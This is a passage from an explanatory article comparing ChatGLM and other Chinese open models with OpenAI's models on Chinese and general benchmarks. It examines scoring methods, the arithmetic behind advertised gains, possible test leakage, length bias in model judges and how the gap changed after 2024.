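| ChatGPT | 51.0 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | – | – | 48.9 |
| GLM-130B | 44.0 | 40.3 | – |
| Falcon-40B | – | – | 41.5 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 38.9 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| MOSS | 33.1 | 31.1 | Under 30 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

GPT-4 scored highest on both C-Eval and CMMLU, although OpenAI had not built it specifically for Chinese. ChatGPT came second on C-Eval, but two Chinese open models with 13 billion parameters beat it on CMMLU. Baichuan-13B was barely ahead with 55.8%, and its successor Baichuan2-13B scored 61.9%. Li and colleagues also tested MOSS but left models that scored under 30 out of their main table.

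Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised ChatGPT's score on C-Eval and lowered ChatGLM-6B's, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Huang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data of the weaker chat models contained few prompts with solved examples. Testing without examples makes ChatGLM-6B look better and is also closer to ordinary use, since few people give a chatbot solved questions before asking their own.

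The gap also depends on the subject. Without examples, GLM-130B was only 1.1 points behind ChatGPT in the humanities and 2.2 in the social sciences, but 12.3 in science and technology. Knowledge of Chinese history or law comes more directly from Chinese text, while physics and mathematics require more reasoning.

Falcon-40B beat ChatGLM-6B overall, and by almost two points on subjects specific to China, which is surprising because its planned training text included no Chinese. Some Chinese probably remained on web pages that the language filter classified as English or another European language, and Falcon-40B has more than six times as many parameters as ChatGLM-6B. The test only required choosing a letter, so it doesn't measure how well Falcon-40B writes Chinese.

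Li and colleagues also graded open and closed models differently. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote answers, and a program extracted the letter from each. For open models, the program compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, the method Li and colleagues had found most effective. When both kinds of model wrote answers without being given examples, ChatGPT scored 53.1% and ChatGLM2-6B scored 49.6%, a gap of 3.5 points, which is about half the gap in the main table.

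An average can also hide a weakness on one type of question. About a tenth of the CMMLU questions list several statements and ask which combination is correct. ChatGLM2-6B got 28.8% of these right, close to guessing, compared with 50.8% of the other questions. ChatGPT got 34.9% of these and 53.9% of the others, and GPT-4 got 51.1% and 69.7%. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGLM2-6B to analyse the question step by step, its score on these questions rose to 36.7%.

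*M3KE* (2023), another collection of Chinese exam questions with four options each, ranks MOSS ahead of ChatGLM-6B, the reverse of C-Eval. MOSS scored 25.1% without examples and 26.8% with five, while ChatGLM-6B scored 23.6% and 17.1%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 17.1% suggests that ChatGLM-6B often wrote something the grading program could not read as an answer. If so, the test partly measured whether the model followed the expected format.

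A better prompt can help ChatGPT, too. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) tests everyday knowledge of China with seven kinds of task. When asked directly, ChatGLM3-6B and GPT-3.5 scored about the same, averaging 51.0% and 52.9%. GPT-3.5 rose to 61.6% when it reasoned in Chinese first, and to 74.4% with a prompt that had it restate the question in English and solve it step by step. ChatGLM3-6B scored highest in one category, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-3.5 and 78% for GPT-4.

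The name of an open model can be as ambiguous as "GPT-4". *网址:Leaderboard*, a repost of C-Eval's public ranking from summer 2023, lists ChatGLM2 with 71.1%, above GPT-4. This can't be the downloadable ChatGLM2-6B, which scored about 20 points lower according to its developers, so it was presumably a larger version. ChatGLM2's developers submitted the result themselves. Models that the C-Eval team tested are marked with an asterisk. The ranking also mixes test conditions, since it shows ChatGLM-6B's score without examples beside LLaMA's score with five.

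### Open questions and human votes

On AlignBench, whose open-ended Chinese questions GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, ChatGLM's developers report these overall scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 8.01 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 7.53 |
| ChatGLM with 32 billion parameters, after PPO | 6.75 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, June 2023 | 6.08 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, after PPO | 4.90 |

The larger ChatGLM beat GPT-3.5 in all eight categories, by the most in advanced Chinese (1.16 points) and the least in mathematics (0.17). It was already ahead of GPT-3.5 before reinforcement learning, with a score of 6.37. It also scored higher than GPT-4 on open questions and role-playing, but was 1.7 points behind GPT-4 in mathematics.

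This is the strongest evidence that a ChatGLM model had overtaken the original ChatGPT in Chinese by late 2023, but the only ChatGLM chatbots that Zeng and colleagues list as released by then had 6 billion parameters. The version people could run at home still scored more than a point below GPT-3.5. The comparison is also not entirely even. The scores for OpenAI's models came from the original AlignBench paper, which allowed some randomness in the answers, while the ChatGLM models always chose the most probable token, which the developers say usually lowers scores slightly.

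In 2024, the team switched to a revised AlignBench with better reference answers, many of them supported by web pages. On this version, the June 2023 GPT-4 scored 7.46 instead of 7.53, and the first GLM-4 scored 7.66 instead of 7.75, so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. The May 2024 GLM-4 and the latest GPT-4 Turbo both scored 8.00 on the revised version. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless write that GLM-4 outperformed GPT-4 Turbo in general.

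Chatbot Arena uses human judges. Visitors to this website type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings, and a model's expected share of wins depends on its lead $\Delta$ in rating points:

$$p(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In May 2023, ChatGLM-6B was about 240 points behind GPT-3.5-Turbo, a gap that predicts it would lose about four out of five comparisons between the two. Most voters wrote in English, so this probably understates how well it did in Chinese. The votes avoid leaked exam questions because every visitor brings a new prompt. But visitors rarely check facts, so a confident, well-formatted answer can win even if it contains a mistake.

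### ChatGLM2's advertised gains

The model card for *ChatGLM2-6B* advertises improvements over the first generation of 23% on MMLU, 33% on C-Eval, 571% on GSM8K and 60% on BBH. These are relative gains, so a very low starting score makes them look enormous. The project's README page gives the scores from which the percentages can be checked:

| Test | ChatGLM-6B, chat | ChatGLM2-6B, base | ChatGLM2-6B, chat | Gain, old chat to new base | Gain, old chat to new chat | Advertised gain |
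|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.63 | 47.86 | 45.46 | 18% | 12% | 23% |
| C-Eval | 38.9 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 33% | 29% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 4.82 | 32.37 | 28.05 | 572% | 482% | 571% |
| BBH | 18.73 | 33.68 | 30.00 | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Apart from rounding, the gains on GSM8K and C-Eval match a comparison of the new base model with the old chat model. The gain on BBH matches a comparison of the two chat models. Between the two chat models, the GSM8K score rose by 482%, from about one problem in twenty to more than one in four. GPT-3.5 solved 57%, according to OpenAI.

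Neither comparison gives the 23% figure for MMLU. The new base model's MMLU score of 47.86 is 23% higher than the old model's C-Eval score of 38.9, so the developers may have divided by the wrong number.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the gains for MMLU, GSM8K and BBH in 2024, but the scores in the same paper don't fit them:

| Test | ChatGLM-6B | ChatGLM2-6B | Gain from these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
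| MMLU | 25.2 | 45.2 | 79% |
| C-Eval | 23.7 | 51.7 | 118% |
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 25.9 | 1,627% |
| BBH | 0.0 | 29.2 | Undefined |

The new model's scores are similar to those on the README page, but the old model's are far lower. ChatGLM-6B's scores on MMLU and C-Eval are about what guessing would produce, although Huang and colleagues had measured 38.9% on C-Eval. Its score of zero on BBH is even harder to explain by a lack of ability, since many BBH questions have only a few possible answers and guessing would get some right. Most likely, the team used prompts designed for base models in 2024, and ChatGLM-6B did not answer in the form that the grading program expected.

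An outside test supports the developers' figures for the newer model. EvalScope, a testing toolkit, reports an MMLU score of 42.9% for ChatGLM2-6B with five examples, about two points below the developers' figure. It reports 58.6% for the ChatGLM3-6B base model, compared with the developers' 61.4%. Scores commonly differ by two or three points between test programs, so a claimed lead of that size is weak evidence unless the same program tested both models.

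### Chat versions that score below their base models

On all four tests on the README page, the chat version of ChatGLM2-6B scored lower than the base model from which the team had made it. The loss ranges from 1.6 points on C-Eval to 4.3 on GSM8K. GLM-4-9B shows a more mixed pattern in the results of Zeng and colleagues:

| Test | GLM-4-9B, base | GLM-4-9B, chat |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.7 | 72.4 |
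| GSM8K | 84.0 | 79.6 |
| MATH | 30.4 | 50.6 |
| BBH | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| GPQA | 34.3 | 28.8 |
| HumanEval | 70.1 | 71.8 |

The losses could be a real alignment tax, like the one OpenAI found in InstructGPT. Training on conversations changes the model's parameters, which can damage abilities the conversations don't exercise. The 20-point gain on MATH fits this explanation, because the fine-tuning data probably contained many worked solutions to harder problems.

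However, part of the loss may come from how the models were tested. For MMLU and C-Eval, ChatGLM2's developers gave the base model solved examples and had it answer immediately, while the chat version got no examples and reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues found that even one example in the prompt helps base models and hurts fine-tuned ones, so no single prompt is fair to both.

A loss of one or two points on MMLU is weak evidence that fine-tuning removed knowledge, because a second evaluation may not reproduce it. Baichuan2-7B, another Chinese model, scored 54.2% as a base model and 52.9% as a chat model according to its developers, but 47.8% and 48.4% in EvalScope's run. Fine-tuning raised MOSS's MMLU score.

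### Leaked questions

A test measures memory rather than ability if its questions and answers were in the model's training text. This happens easily because developers collect much of the web, where exam questions are common. Huang and colleagues therefore avoided the official national exams and took questions mainly from mock exams and small local ones, mostly in PDF and Word files, which are harder for a web crawler to use than ordinary pages. They also keep the answers to the main test set secret, so developers must submit their model's answers to a website for grading.

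Li and colleagues took more than 80% of CMMLU's material from PDF files, but they published all the answers so that anyone could run the test. A model from 2024 or later may therefore have seen all of CMMLU in training, and the researchers concede that no public test can rule this out.

*Can Large Language Model Comprehend Ancient Chinese?* (2023) combines existing questions with new ones generated by a program. ChatGLM2 was the only model that did better on the existing questions, which is one possible sign that they had leaked into its training data. But the existing questions also cover different topics, such as ancient medicine and literature, and the model may just have been better at those.

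Testers can look for memorised answers by reordering the options or rephrasing the question, since a model that is good at the subject should still answer correctly. All three generations of ChatGLM-6B are sensitive to such changes, especially to rephrasing. A model that is weak in the subject would also change its answers, so this sensitivity doesn't prove that the test questions leaked into the training data.

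Another check is to compare an old test with a new one of the same skill. Zeng and colleagues note that HumanEval problems have turned up in the training data of several models, so they also used NaturalCodeBench, which bases its programming tasks on real users' requests. GLM-4 scored 11.5 points above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on HumanEval, but 5.7 points below the June 2023 version on NaturalCodeBench. Leaked problems could explain part of this reversal, but so could the difficulty of the tasks, because HumanEval consists mostly of beginners' exercises and real requests are usually more complicated.

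### Judges that favour long answers

Model judges avoid some of the problems of multiple-choice tests because they can grade advice, stories and explanations, but they have their own biases. GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, even when the extra text adds nothing. It can also favour the answer that comes first in the prompt, and it may favour answers that sound like its own, which would help every chatbot trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

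In 2024, Dubois and colleagues at Stanford measured the effect of answer length on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. They used GPT-4 Turbo as both the tested model and the reference, so it should have won half of the comparisons. The same model won 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. They then used a statistical model to estimate what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

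AlignBench doesn't correct for answer length. Reinforcement learning made the larger ChatGLM's answers about a quarter longer, so part of its 0.67-point lead over GPT-3.5 may come from length. The model already led by 0.29 points before reinforcement learning, so this increase can't explain that part of the lead. But the published results don't include the length of GPT-3.5's answers, so they don't show whether length contributed to the earlier lead.

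The effect of answer order is easier to control. Testers can run each comparison twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if the judge chooses the same answer both times. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they did this for MOSS.

### The gap since 2024

Open models caught up with the original ChatGPT within a year or two. Falcon-180B matched GPT-3.5's 70% on MMLU in September 2023. In June 2024, the chat version of GLM-4-9B scored 72.4%, though it has a twentieth as many parameters as Falcon-180B and fits on a single graphics card. GPT-4 was harder to match. The large GLM-4 took 14 months to overtake the first version of GPT-4 on most tests, and its developers offered it only as a service.

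The tests from 2023 can no longer measure the differences between the leading models. GPT-4 Turbo already solved more than 95% of GSM8K in 2024, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher. Developers, including the GLM team, now mostly compare their models on long programming tasks and tool use. These results also depend on the software that lets a model run commands and limits its time or budget.

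By late 2026, the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers and were some months behind the best closed ones. Falcon's developers have concentrated on smaller models. Their largest Falcon-H1 model, from 2025, has 34 billion parameters, and they compared it mainly with other open models of up to about 70 billion.
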